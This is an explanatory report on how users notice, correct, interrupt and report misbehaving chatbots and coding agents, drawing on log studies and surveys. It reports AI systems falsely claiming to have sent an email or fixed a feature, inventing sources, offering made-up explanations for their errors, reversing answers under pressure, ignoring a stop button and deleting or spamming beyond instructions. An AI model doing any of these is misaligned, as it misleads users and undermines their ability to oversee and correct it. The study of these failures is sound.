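# What users do when a deployed chatbot misbehaves

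## What a user can do, and what would count as oversight

Chatbots are programs that answer people's messages in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and compose replies one small piece at a time. Some replies are false, harmful or manipulative, or go against the user's instructions. Misbehaviour includes all of these, whether or not the user notices, as well as actions, since many chatbots can now send messages, edit files and operate other software.

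Companies test their models before release and run automatic checks afterwards, but when a reply goes wrong, the user is usually the only human present. Google told users in its *Gemini Apps FAQ* that it "relies on people to give feedback on answers that don't seem right". If users as a group reliably noticed faults and got them stopped or corrected, they would form an oversight layer in addition to the company's own safeguards. Whether they do depends first on what a user can do about a bad reply.

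### One bad turn

A user asks Claude to email her landlord about a broken boiler. Claude replies that the email is on its way, but no email exists. This is one bad turn, where a turn is a user's message and the model's reply or work in response.

*Claude is producing links that don't work*, an Anthropic help page from when Claude could only write text, tells users that Claude has no access to email, even if it claims otherwise. A user who knew this could dismiss any claim by Claude to have sent an email. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that tracks AI incidents, recorded in *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) that Claude can now send emails, and can do so without asking if the user turns off the confirmation step. The claim might therefore be true today, and the user has to check her sent folder to find out.

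If she looks in the folder and finds nothing, she can write back that it is empty (a repair) or ask for the email again in other words (a reformulation). She can press regenerate, which discards the reply and draws a new one. She can edit her original message, press stop if the model is still writing or acting, or open a new chat. She can leave and phone the landlord. She can press thumbs-down, file a report for someone to review, or post a screenshot in public. She may also do nothing, perhaps because she never looked in the folder.

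### How the controls work

A model bases each reply on its context, which is the text it receives as input. This is normally the whole conversation so far plus any stored notes about the user. Most of the user's options for responding to misbehavior differ in what they leave in the context.

| Move | What the model has to work from next |
|---|---|
| Correct | The whole conversation, bad reply included, plus the correction |
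| Rephrase | The whole conversation, bad reply included, plus the new wording |
| Regenerate | The conversation up to the user's message, without the bad reply |
| Edit an earlier message | The conversation up to that message in its new wording, and nothing after it |
| New chat | The new message, plus memory and standing instructions if these are on |

Regenerating works because a model chooses each piece of text partly by chance, so one context can yield many replies. Ably, a company that sells messaging software to developers, explains in *Edit and regenerate* that its version adds the new reply alongside the old one, under the same user message. Regenerating helps if the first reply was bad luck, but much less if the cause lies in the user's question or the model's training, because neither has changed. A user who regenerates until she gets an answer she likes also hasn't checked whether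 that answer is right.

According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, the regenerate control works only on the most recent reply. Cloudscape, a design system for software interfaces, describes a pattern in which regenerating a reply removes all later messages to keep the conversation consistent.

Editing removes the bad turn and everything after it, whereas a correction leaves the false claim in the context, where later replies may still build on it. *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) is a guide that Claude drafted and the small site Artificial Ideas published. It reports that in May 2026 Claude and ChatGPT let users return to the old version through a small pair of arrows, while Gemini overwrote it permanently.

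ChatGPT's version arrows have since proved unreliable. In *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user said they disappeared on 20 August 2026. Another had recently copied part of a message into an Outlook draft before editing it, because they feared losing the original. A complaint in *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT* describes the replacement, which opens an older version only as a separate chat. These complaints come from a handful of regular users who worry mostly about losing work. But the discarded branch is also evidence of the misbehaviour, so a user who edits away a bad reply may have nothing left to report or photograph.

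Users may be unable to fix older faults by editing or retrying. AI Productivity, a small tips site, reported that OpenAI had limited editing in ChatGPT to the latest message and retrying to the latest reply. Users can get around this with the branching feature described in Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature* (2025), which lets them pick any message and open a new chat containing the history up to that point. If they pick a message from before the fault, the new chat will not contain the fault.

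The stop button halts a chatbot's output, and in a plain conversation there is little else to halt. According to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT*, users have been able since November 2025 to add a correction during a long answer without starting again. Stopping an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using other software, does not undo what it has already done, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a snapshot before each user message so that the user can rewind, but Anthropic warns that rewinding reverses only the edits Claude made with its own file-editing tools. It does not reverse changes Claude made by running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude gives parts of a job to.

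A stop button does not always work. Around the start of 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained in *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat* that the agent had announced it had stopped and then begun a new task. A respondent in another thread, *Cursor won't stop sometimes*, called this a known issue and suggested closing the chat as a last resort. A stop button is also useful only when someone is there to press it. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", which its *ChatGPT release notes* describe as always-on agents that keep working between conversations, so a dot may misbehave while its owner is asleep.

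A new chat clears the context, except for a growing range of information that can carry over. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a new chat can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting the old chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. So if the problem began with something false that the system had stored about the user, it can recur in a new chat. Even a temporary chat may use existing memories. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* tells users to choose "Unpersonalized" before the first message, because they cannot switch afterwards.

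### Who else finds out

Correcting, rephrasing, regenerating, editing, stopping and starting over each change only one user's conversation, but the company may still learn from them. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train its models on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but that it does not train on temporary chats or, by default, on business ones. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it uses consumer chats when the user has allowed it or when a conversation has been flagged for safety review. A typed correction can therefore become training data without anyone reading it as a complaint. It is implicit feedback, which means the company has to infer the user's dissatisfaction from what they write or do next.

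Ratings are explicit feedback, meaning the user gives them on purpose, but they also send the company the conversation. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Google attaches the conversation, along with uploaded files and personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps, and trained reviewers may read it. According to *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years.

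Reviewers need to see the conversation to understand what went wrong. But users give up privacy by sharing it, and they give up the most when the conversation is most private, which is also when a harmful reply may matter most. Separating the conversation from the user's identity protects some of that privacy, though a reviewer who does not know whose conversation it is presumably cannot write back.

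Users can report a particular reply to ask for someone to look at it. In ChatGPT, one way to do this is through the thumbs-down button. They can also post about the reply publicly, which may never reach the company but can warn other users directly. Users who just leave neither request a review nor warn anyone, and the company may see that they have gone without learning why.

A user can protect herself from a fault without protecting anyone else. If the boiler email goes out on the second attempt, she has solved her own problem, but the next customer meets the same fault. Companies' advice often focuses on the user's own problem too. Replying to an angry review of the Gemini app on Apple's App Store, the developer said its team was looking into the problem and suggested starting a new conversation, rephrasing the prompt or trying again later. These steps might help the reviewer, but they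 don't give Google any information about the fault.

### How easily a user can see the fault

Some misbehaviour is obvious to the user without any investigation, such as an insult or an agent that carries on after being told to stop. The user may still dismiss it.

Users can check a chatbot's factual claims, with effort. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can produce convincing quotations with no basis in fact, and asks users to scrutinise high-stakes advice and open the sources it cites. This is sensible advice, but some claims are much harder to check than others. Looking in a sent folder takes ten seconds, while checking a medical claim may require the very knowledge the user went to the chatbot to get. A patient reading a confident answer may miss a wrong dose that a pharmacist would spot immediately.

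Misbehaviour is hardest to catch when it pleases the user, as flattery and encouragement of a delusion can. Both are forms of sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. If a chatbot tells a man that his business plan is brilliant, nothing prompts him to check. Someone with a delusion may take the model's agreement as outside confirmation. Either of them might give the response a thumbs-up. Complaint counts will therefore tend to understate how common sycophancy is.

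### A test in five steps

For users to work as an oversight layer, five things have to happen:

1. The user notices the fault.
2. She chooses to act on it.
3. She has a control that works.
4. Her signal reaches someone able to change the product.
5. A change follows.

A user needs only the first three steps to protect herself in one conversation, but she needs all five to protect others. Some cases are lost at each step. If half of the remaining cases dropped out each time, only one in 32, about 3%, would end in a change.

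A company can learn of a fault even if most users never report it. Let *p* be the chance that a person who meets a fault reports it to someone who can act on it, and let *n* be the number of people who meet it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one report gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 63% when a thousand people meet the fault and more than 99% when five thousand do. Oversight of common, visible faults can therefore be decent even when reporting rates are very low. Low rates are a more serious problem for rare faults, for faults that do irreversible damage to the first person who meets them, and for sycophancy, where *p* may be close to zero for nearly everybody. Even when a report gets through, the company may not treat it as part of a pattern.

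*Constraining Participation* (2024), by Ned Cooper and Alexandra Zafiroglu of the Australian National University, offers some early evidence on the later steps. It reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of the 78 who had not used any of the feedback controls, 34.6% said they did not know the option existed, which was the most common explanation. Of the 152 who had sent written comments, 11.2%, or about 17 people, had heard back from OpenAI. Asked whether the company had addressed their reason for writing, 47.4% neither agreed nor disagreed, as one might expect if they had no way of knowing. The respondents were early adopters, many of them recruited because they had given feedback, and Cooper and Zafiroglu do not claim that they represent users in general. The lack of replies also does not prove that OpenAI did nothing, because a company can fix a fault without telling the person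 who reported it.

User reports have helped reduce a chatbot's faults at least once. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI combined replies that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue with other labelled data, and used the result in training that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. Users were able to check replies for this kind of fault, and enough of them did.

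## What chat logs show users doing after a bad answer

Chat logs record what users do after a bad reply as it happens, while surveys depend on what users remember. But logs leave out what users were thinking and anything they did outside the chat. Two large log studies from 2026 count different conversations, so their results can both be right even though they seem to disagree about how alert users are. Researchers at Stanford found that most Claude users who ran into trouble tried to fix it. A study of older ChatGPT conversations found that nearly four in five failures drew no complaint.

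### Trouble in half of all conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 249,834 conversations on Claude's consumer website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample covers free and paying users but excludes Anthropic's agents, such as Claude Code, whose users intervene at different moments and in different ways.

Shao and colleagues studied these conversations without reading them. They wrote a list of questions, and Anthropic ran the questions through Clio, its tool for studying conversations without exposing them. A Claude model answered each question for each conversation, and Clio grouped similar answers. The researchers received only each group's size and description, along with statistics on how the groups overlapped.

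The model classified 49.7% of conversations as containing friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. The user alone caused the friction in 19.4% of these conversations, nearly always by making a request that was too vague. Claude alone caused it in 38.6%, more often because it lacked an ability the task required (28.5%) than because it made something up (8.3%). Both contributed in the other 42.0%, typically when a vague request led Claude to guess wrongly what the user wanted.

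Even the 8.3% comes to about 10,000 conversations with invented material, counting only those a model could recognise from the transcript. Inventions that neither the user nor the labelling model noticed would not count as friction.

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, the user tried to get past it. The most common response was a repair, in 49.7% of these conversations (the overall friction rate is the same by coincidence). Another 22.3% involved a reformulation. Users started over in 0.8%, but this counts only people who did so inside the same chat. The logs don't show whether someone left to open a new chat or use a search engine. Outright rejection of Claude's output was also rare, at 1–2% of conversations whatever the stakes, but this too counts only rejection that users showed in the chat.

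Some of this activity only loosely resembles oversight. Shao and colleagues count pasting in the text of a web page that Claude could not open as a repair. This gets the work done, but the user has not corrected anything. They also count users as active if they responded to a refusal by pleading urgency, appealing to emotion or claiming authority. If Claude was right to refuse, these users were working against a safeguard.

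The model classed only 0.9% of all conversations as rude. It classed 81.5% as blunt, meaning terse requests with no softening language. A company that searched its logs for angry customers would miss nearly everyone who had a problem.

These percentages are approximate. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT logs. At first, the model's labels matched their own only 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until the match on those conversations reached 100%. This is a weak check, because they tuned the wording on the same examples they used to judge it. They also couldn't check any label against a real Claude conversation because of the privacy arrangement.

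### Telling the model what is wrong

The labelling model also classified whether friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, better output or some learning. Repairs were productive in 61.8% of cases, and questions that probed for a misunderstanding in 67.1%. Among more specific moves, challenging Claude's reasoning was productive most often, at 81.5%, compared with 80.3% for asking for a simpler output and 76.8% for correcting a factual error.

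Rewording the same request worked less well. It left users worse off or no further along in 19.8% of cases, and in 40.4% when they had removed an image and tried again. A reworded request may add no new information, whereas an objection to a particular step identifies what the model should recheck.

Users who challenge Claude's reasoning probably know the subject better than users who only rephrase their request, and that knowledge may explain much of their success. It therefore doesn't follow that every user should start doing the same.

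A productive outcome may also be false, since a conversation can proceed smoothly after a user wrongly "corrects" a chatbot and it gives in. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis on how users challenge chatbot errors, reproduces a test in which Pütz and Esposito asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is a prime number. It said no. When asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said yes, which is right. When asked whether it was sure now, it went back to no. Neither follow-up question indicated which answer was right, but each expressed doubt, and ChatGPT changed its answer both times, so a chatbot's acceptance of a correction can be weak evidence that the correction is right.

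### When more is at stake

User oversight matters most where errors do the most damage, so Shao and colleagues sorted tasks by their stakes. The top tier covers tasks that are irreversible or have major public, financial or legal consequences, such as a regulatory filing. It accounts for 12% of the conversations that involved a task.

Users were more careful with high-stakes work in some respects. They used Claude's output unchanged in 13% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 21% of trivial ones. The high-stakes conversations were also nearly twice as long, at 12.4 turns against 6.5.

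The share of users who substantially reworked the output rose from 46% on trivial tasks to 60% on the second-highest tier, then fell to 52% on the highest. Critique, where the user found fault and asked for specific changes, was most common on moderately important internal work, at 18%, and also fell on the highest tier. But the share of users asking Claude to explain itself rose from 11% on the second-highest tier to 21% on the highest.

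Shao and colleagues interpret the explanations in two ways. They describe users in their results as scrutinising the output closely before relying on it, but warn in their conclusion that human oversight may weaken "precisely where it matters most". The data fit either view. A user who asks what a contract clause means may be checking Claude's draft, or she may be unable to judge the draft and about to sign it. Legal and financial advice had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, and many people ask for such advice because they lack the expertise themselves. For them, Claude's explanation is a poor check on its draft because it comes from the model that may have made the mistake.

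### Failures without a complaint

Searching chat logs for friction mostly finds failures that users noticed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures whether or not the user had reacted. They used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, which offered free access to ChatGPT's models to people willing to have their chats released. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so the replies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the findings are best treated as historical.

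Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, classified 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. Among these failures, 12% were visible, meaning that the user corrected the chatbot, complained, repeated the request or otherwise reacted. Another 9% were mixed, because the user caught one problem and missed another. The remaining 79% were invisible, with no overt sign from the user that anything had gone wrong.

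Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into recurring types, and a conversation could belong to several. Three types were each more common than all the visible failures put together:

- In a **walkaway**, the most frequent type, the conversation stops with the user's need unmet and no complaint.
- In a **silent mismatch**, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant to ask.
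- In a **confidence trap**, it gives a wrong answer with complete assurance and the user accepts it.

Rarer types include the "death spiral", where the chatbot keeps giving nearly the same reply no matter how often the user corrects it, and the "drift", where the conversation moves away from what the user wanted.

Chatbots sometimes made their failures harder to notice by pretending to have done what the user asked. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) found 450 WildChat conversations about programming in which the user assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked, such as opening a link or running code. The chatbot refused outright in only a minority of them. In others it made up a result, much as Claude did with the boiler email it never sent. Among the most common misunderstandings, refusals were rarest where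 a result was easiest to fake. Many chatbots can now open links and run code, so users should make these mistakes less often. Made-up results are still hard to spot, though, because a summary of a page the model never opened can look just like a real one.

Whether someone knows enough to object also depends on the task. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Faulty code tends to be noticed when someone runs it, and Potts and Sudhof add that the people asking for code are often experts who are inclined to object. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, where a reply can miss the user's intention without being wrong about anything.

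Some of these labels are more reliable than others. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI", and Opus then used only a summary of the tags to decide whether there had been a failure. When GPT-5.4 did the same, the two models agreed on 94% of the failure labels, compared with 86% when they worked from the transcripts alone. Some of that increase is expected because both models read the same short summary.

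Agreement on the tags was lower. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the chatbot but only 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error. The models were thus better at recognising a user's correction than at identifying a factual error. Some of the "invisible failures" may be replies that a stronger model rated inadequate but the user was happy with.

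### Chats with only one turn

A larger problem with the 79% figure is that a one-turn chat ends with the model's reply, so the user has no later message in which to object. If that reply was a failure, it counts as invisible whatever the user thought of it. One-turn chats made up 63% of the sample. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at the longer chats, the invisible share fell to 50%.

The paper's counts allow a rough estimate of how many of the 49,368 invisible failures were in one-turn chats. Users reacted to at least one problem in 13,189 failed conversations, all of which should be longer chats. If these make up half of the failures in longer chats, then about 13,000 invisible failures were also in longer chats, which leaves some 36,000 in chats where the user never wrote a second message. A smaller sample in the same paper suggests a lower failure rate for one-turn chats, which would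 reduce that number to about 26,000. On either estimate, more than half of the invisible failures were in one-turn chats, where the log could not have shown an objection.

The 50% for longer chats may also be too high. If the failure comes in the last reply of a ten-turn conversation, the log again ends before the user could respond. Potts and Sudhof still found walkaways in over 65% of the longer chats, which suggests that this happened often. But people in longer chats had shown they were willing to write back, and many failures still passed without comment.

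Potts and Sudhof also tested whether better models would fail less often. They took 2,000 one-turn requests from WildChat and had four newer models answer them, two from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4). The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The new rate may be somewhat too low, because Opus graded its own replies and those of its peers, and a judge is less likely to spot mistakes it would make itself.

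Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. That result was almost certain, because no user ever saw the new replies and a one-turn chat ends before the user can react. The rerun is good evidence that failures became rarer and that the same three types still dominated, but it provides no evidence about whether people notice the failures of newer models.

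### How both findings can hold

Shao and colleagues studied what users did in conversations with friction, while Potts and Sudhof studied conversations with a failure, including those where the user's behaviour showed no sign of it. A high rate of user action in the first, smaller group is compatible with a low rate in the second.

If 100 failed conversations divided as Potts and Sudhof's did, users would react in 21 of them, counting the mixed cases, and stay silent in 79. Suppose a search of the same 100 conversations for friction found those 21 plus six silent cases in which the trouble is plain from the transcript, for example because the chatbot says it cannot open a file and the user changes the subject. Users would then have reacted in 21 of the 27 conversations with friction, or 78%. The six is invented, chosen to bring the result close to what Shao and colleagues found. The second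 column repeats the calculation with the 50% figure for longer chats.

| | 100 failures in chats of any length | 100 failures in longer chats |
|---|---|---|
| User reacts | 21 | 50 |
| User is silent, but the trouble shows | 6 | 14 |
| User is silent and nothing shows | 73 | 36 |
| Conversations with friction | 27 | 64 |
| Share of friction where the user acts | 78% | 78% |
| Share of failures where the user acts | 21% | 50% |

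Users act after friction at the same rate in both columns, although they respond to more than twice as many failures in the second. So the 78.7% from the Claude study indicates that people usually try to do something about a problem once it has surfaced, but it cannot establish how many failures they catch.

The example simplifies the comparison. The Claude conversations are two to three years newer and come from different people, and users caused some of the friction in them. These differences don't change the arithmetic, but they mean nobody can combine the two studies into a single rate at which users now catch chatbot failures.

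### Users who noticed and said nothing

Users can also notice a fault and say nothing about it. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim (2024) asked 107 people to go back through their recent ChatGPT conversations, pick out replies that had dissatisfied them and describe what they did next. Most people were using GPT-3.5 at the time. Filtering left 377 replies from 94 people. Because the users chose the replies themselves, they had almost certainly noticed a problem.

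In about 34% of cases, users did nothing in the conversation about the bad answer. Some gave up on the chat. One user explained, "I ended the conversation as I felt like there was no common understanding." In a log, this would appear as the user leaving.

People who did respond most often spelled out what they wanted in more detail, and they rated this the most effective approach, at 6.0 out of 10. Pointing out an error scored 4.2 and repeating the request 4.0. Overall, 72% of cases of dissatisfaction remained unresolved, including those the user never tried to resolve. Inaccurate information annoyed people most. They usually responded by pointing out or correcting the mistake, but more than half of these complaints went unresolved.

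That is much worse than the 76.8% success rate for factual corrections in the Claude study. Two and a half years of model improvements probably explain part of the gap. The choice of judge may explain another part, since Kim asked the users, while Shao and colleagues used a model that read the transcript.

Responses also varied with how well people said they understood language models. Doing nothing made up 39% of responses among those who rated their understanding as low and 31% among those who rated it as high. Pointing out errors made up 6% of the first group's responses and 19% of the second's. The corrections a company receives are therefore likely to come disproportionately from people who already understand its product.

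Kim's participants also often gave up when ChatGPT refused to answer. In a 2026 experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, participants rated invented answers as more satisfying than refusals. A company that measured quality by user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to prefer invented answers.

Other users keep talking without mentioning that anything is wrong. Researchers have begun to train models to recognise these users from their wording, as in *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), but they still usually look content.

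### What objecting looks like up close

Erdal's thesis adds detail that the large studies lack. Erdal started with nearly a million WildChat conversations, searched for words of correction and repeated chatbot apologies, and found 24 exchanges in which a user kept returning to a plain error. Because the search selected users who object, it cannot show how common objecting is. In six close readings, Erdal shows how hard it can be to tell from a log what a user knows.

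One user asked for a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case about a patient's right to refuse treatment. ChatGPT wrongly wrote that Nancy B. had been sterilised without her consent. The user typed the name of the case again, got the same answer and left without replying. Twenty-nine seconds later, a new chat from the same internet address repeated the request. The user was starting over with a clean context, though anyone reading only the first chat would think they had given up.

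ChatGPT also made mistakes in the new chat. The user wrote that the case was about the right to withdraw medical care. ChatGPT apologised, agreed, and described a woman in a vegetative state whose husband wanted to let her die. The user replied that the woman had made the decision herself. ChatGPT agreed again and said she was in a coma. It got the facts right only after the user pasted in about 175 words from a published account, and in the next paragraph it brought back a family dispute that the pasted text had ruled out. The user then asked for a version without the family. The user didn't call the dispute an error, so a search for complaints would miss this correction.

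Another user asked where the ancient Greek writer Pausanias mentions laurels for Olympic athletes. ChatGPT quoted some lines and linked to the passage. The user followed the link and reported that the lines were not there, but ChatGPT quoted them again at greater length. The user then asked for the full text of the passage. Because that text was already on the linked page, the request worked as a test. ChatGPT invented a still longer passage, and the user left without complaining about it. The user's last message was a polite request, even though they had already checked the source and confirmed the fault with a second check.

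Several users asked ChatGPT to account for its mistakes, which tended to make matters worse. After three dead links to a laptop maker's support page, one wrote, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." ChatGPT replied that the link might have changed since it last checked, but the version in WildChat had no access to the web and could not have checked. Another user asked whether ChatGPT had made up some websites that didn't exist, and it said it had. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", meaning that the chatbot produces the kind of explanation the question calls for without any memory of why it wrote the earlier reply. A user who believes the explanation may stop looking for the real fault, and if she reports the problem, she may pass on a false account of its cause.

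Practice seems to help people cope with bad answers. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 American undergraduates over an academic year. They describe "repair literacy", the skill of diagnosing a chatbot's failures, negotiating with it and recovering. Students learned it by using ChatGPT, since hardly anyone teaches it. The sample is small and consists of volunteers who already used ChatGPT, so it cannot show how many people become good at this.

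An earlier version of the study, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), quotes student objections such as "thats still wrong" and "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence". Messages like these were among the strongest signs that a student was about to stop engaging, so a company trying to learn from them would often have little further conversation to study.

Many of the students appear to have had something outside the chat to check ChatGPT's answers against, such as an answer key or an exercise that rejected the wrong sequence. One told ChatGPT which option was correct and instructed it to give that answer, with reasons, when the question came up again. That instruction would produce a fluent justification whether or not the student was right. Another student argued, "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". The friend's score is some evidence against ChatGPT, but the friend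 lost 16 marks and may have been wrong on this question.

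## How users of coding agents interrupt work in progress

A coding agent can act on its own mistake, whereas a wrong answer in a chat usually does no harm until someone believes it or copies it somewhere. The model requests an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model then requests the next one. This loop normally ends when the model writes a closing reply, so one turn can contain dozens of actions, and the user may read nothing until the last of them has finished.

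In early 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and direct through messaging apps. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly wiped out a developer's work in less time than many people would need to understand what was happening.

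In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classed only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible. Interrupting in time matters most for those actions. In other cases, programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, so they can let an agent finish before objecting.

A user can refuse an action before it happens, interrupt the agent while it is working, or object after it has finished. Studies of coding agents have measured all three.

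### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's study covers people using Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

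Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each step in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

This is plausible, but interruptions could rise even if users were watching less closely. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but once she turns the prompts off, she can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges.

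The experienced group also used the agent unusually often. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have interrupted more often from the start. The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favourably, concluding that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

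Many turns are too short to interrupt, as the median was about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. A user is unlikely to watch the screen throughout a turn that long.

### Why users interrupt

A Claude model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users had received enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Anthropic did not list reasons for the rest.

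At least 19% of interruptions thus had nothing to do with a fault. The 32% group includes both users adding context they forgot to mention, such as that other people share a database, and users correcting misbehaviour, such as Claude editing the wrong file. Similarly, a slow agent is a nuisance, but an agent doing excessive work may be going beyond its instructions.

If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they did so to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns, and only some of those interruptions were responses to misbehaviour. Interruption rates are therefore better evidence that people are steering their agents than that they are catching faults.

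### Most objections come afterwards

Users push back on coding agents much more often than they interrupt them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions containing more than 229,000 user messages. In the Claude Code sessions, which made up about 69% of the total, users interrupted in roughly 4.5% of turns and pushed back after roughly 46%. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem and stop the agent.

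In one example, the interruption was clearly a form of oversight. A user asked for a change to a README, the file that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

The pushback examples include a user who pointed out that the agent had overlooked available data, and another who told it to undo finished work and take a different approach. In a third, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. The agent's false claim was much like Claude's claim to have sent the boiler email.

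The pushback category also includes users who changed their minds. The instructions to the labelling model give "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example. The model's labels were also fairly rough. They matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, while two people working separately agreed on 94% of their cases. So users redirect coding agents very often, but they catch misbehaviour in a smaller, unknown share of turns.

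Users also reject work without saying so. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote remained in the versions users saved, and users deleted about 30% of it outright. Deleting a bad line is a form of oversight that would not show up in a search of the conversation, although users also delete code for other reasons.

Users don't catch every problem through pushback or deletion. They pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code as in other sessions. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in that code, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. Different kinds of project may explain some of the gap. Still, a security weakness is harder to notice than a broken button and may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

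The developers in SWE-chat chose to install a logging tool called Entire and publish their sessions alongside their code. They were early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own project. Sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work were not collected, so the data leave out some of the worst failures and the users who responded by giving up.

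### How often the agent asks first

Agents can also stop by themselves to ask a question. The two studies disagree about how often this happens.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Users | Claude Code users in general | Developers who chose to publish their sessions |
| User interrupts | 5% of turns (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 4.5% of turns |
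| Agent pauses to ask | More often than users interrupt | About 3% of turns |
| User pushes back afterwards | No figure | About 46% of turns |

Baumann and colleagues call their lower figure for agent questions surprising but don't explain it. The most likely explanation is that the studies counted different things. In the SWE-chat example of an agent asking a question, the agent uses a special tool that gives the user a set of options. A count based on that tool would miss questions that an agent asks at the end of an ordinary reply.

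Anthropic instead had a Claude model work out why Claude had stopped. The reasons included offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%) and asking for passwords or other access (12%). This method would give a higher figure even if the agents behaved identically. Differences in users, tasks and model versions may also contribute.

A well-timed question from the agent helps because the user doesn't have to spot the problem herself. But the agent has to recognise that it is unsure. If it confidently misunderstands a request, it will probably carry on without asking.

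### Approval fatigue

Asking before every action may be less safe than it seems, because after enough prompts users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%.

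Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment in the later article is stronger evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

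The testers had less at stake than someone working on their own project. Those who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been the people who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. But even if real developers were three times as vigilant as the testers overall, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

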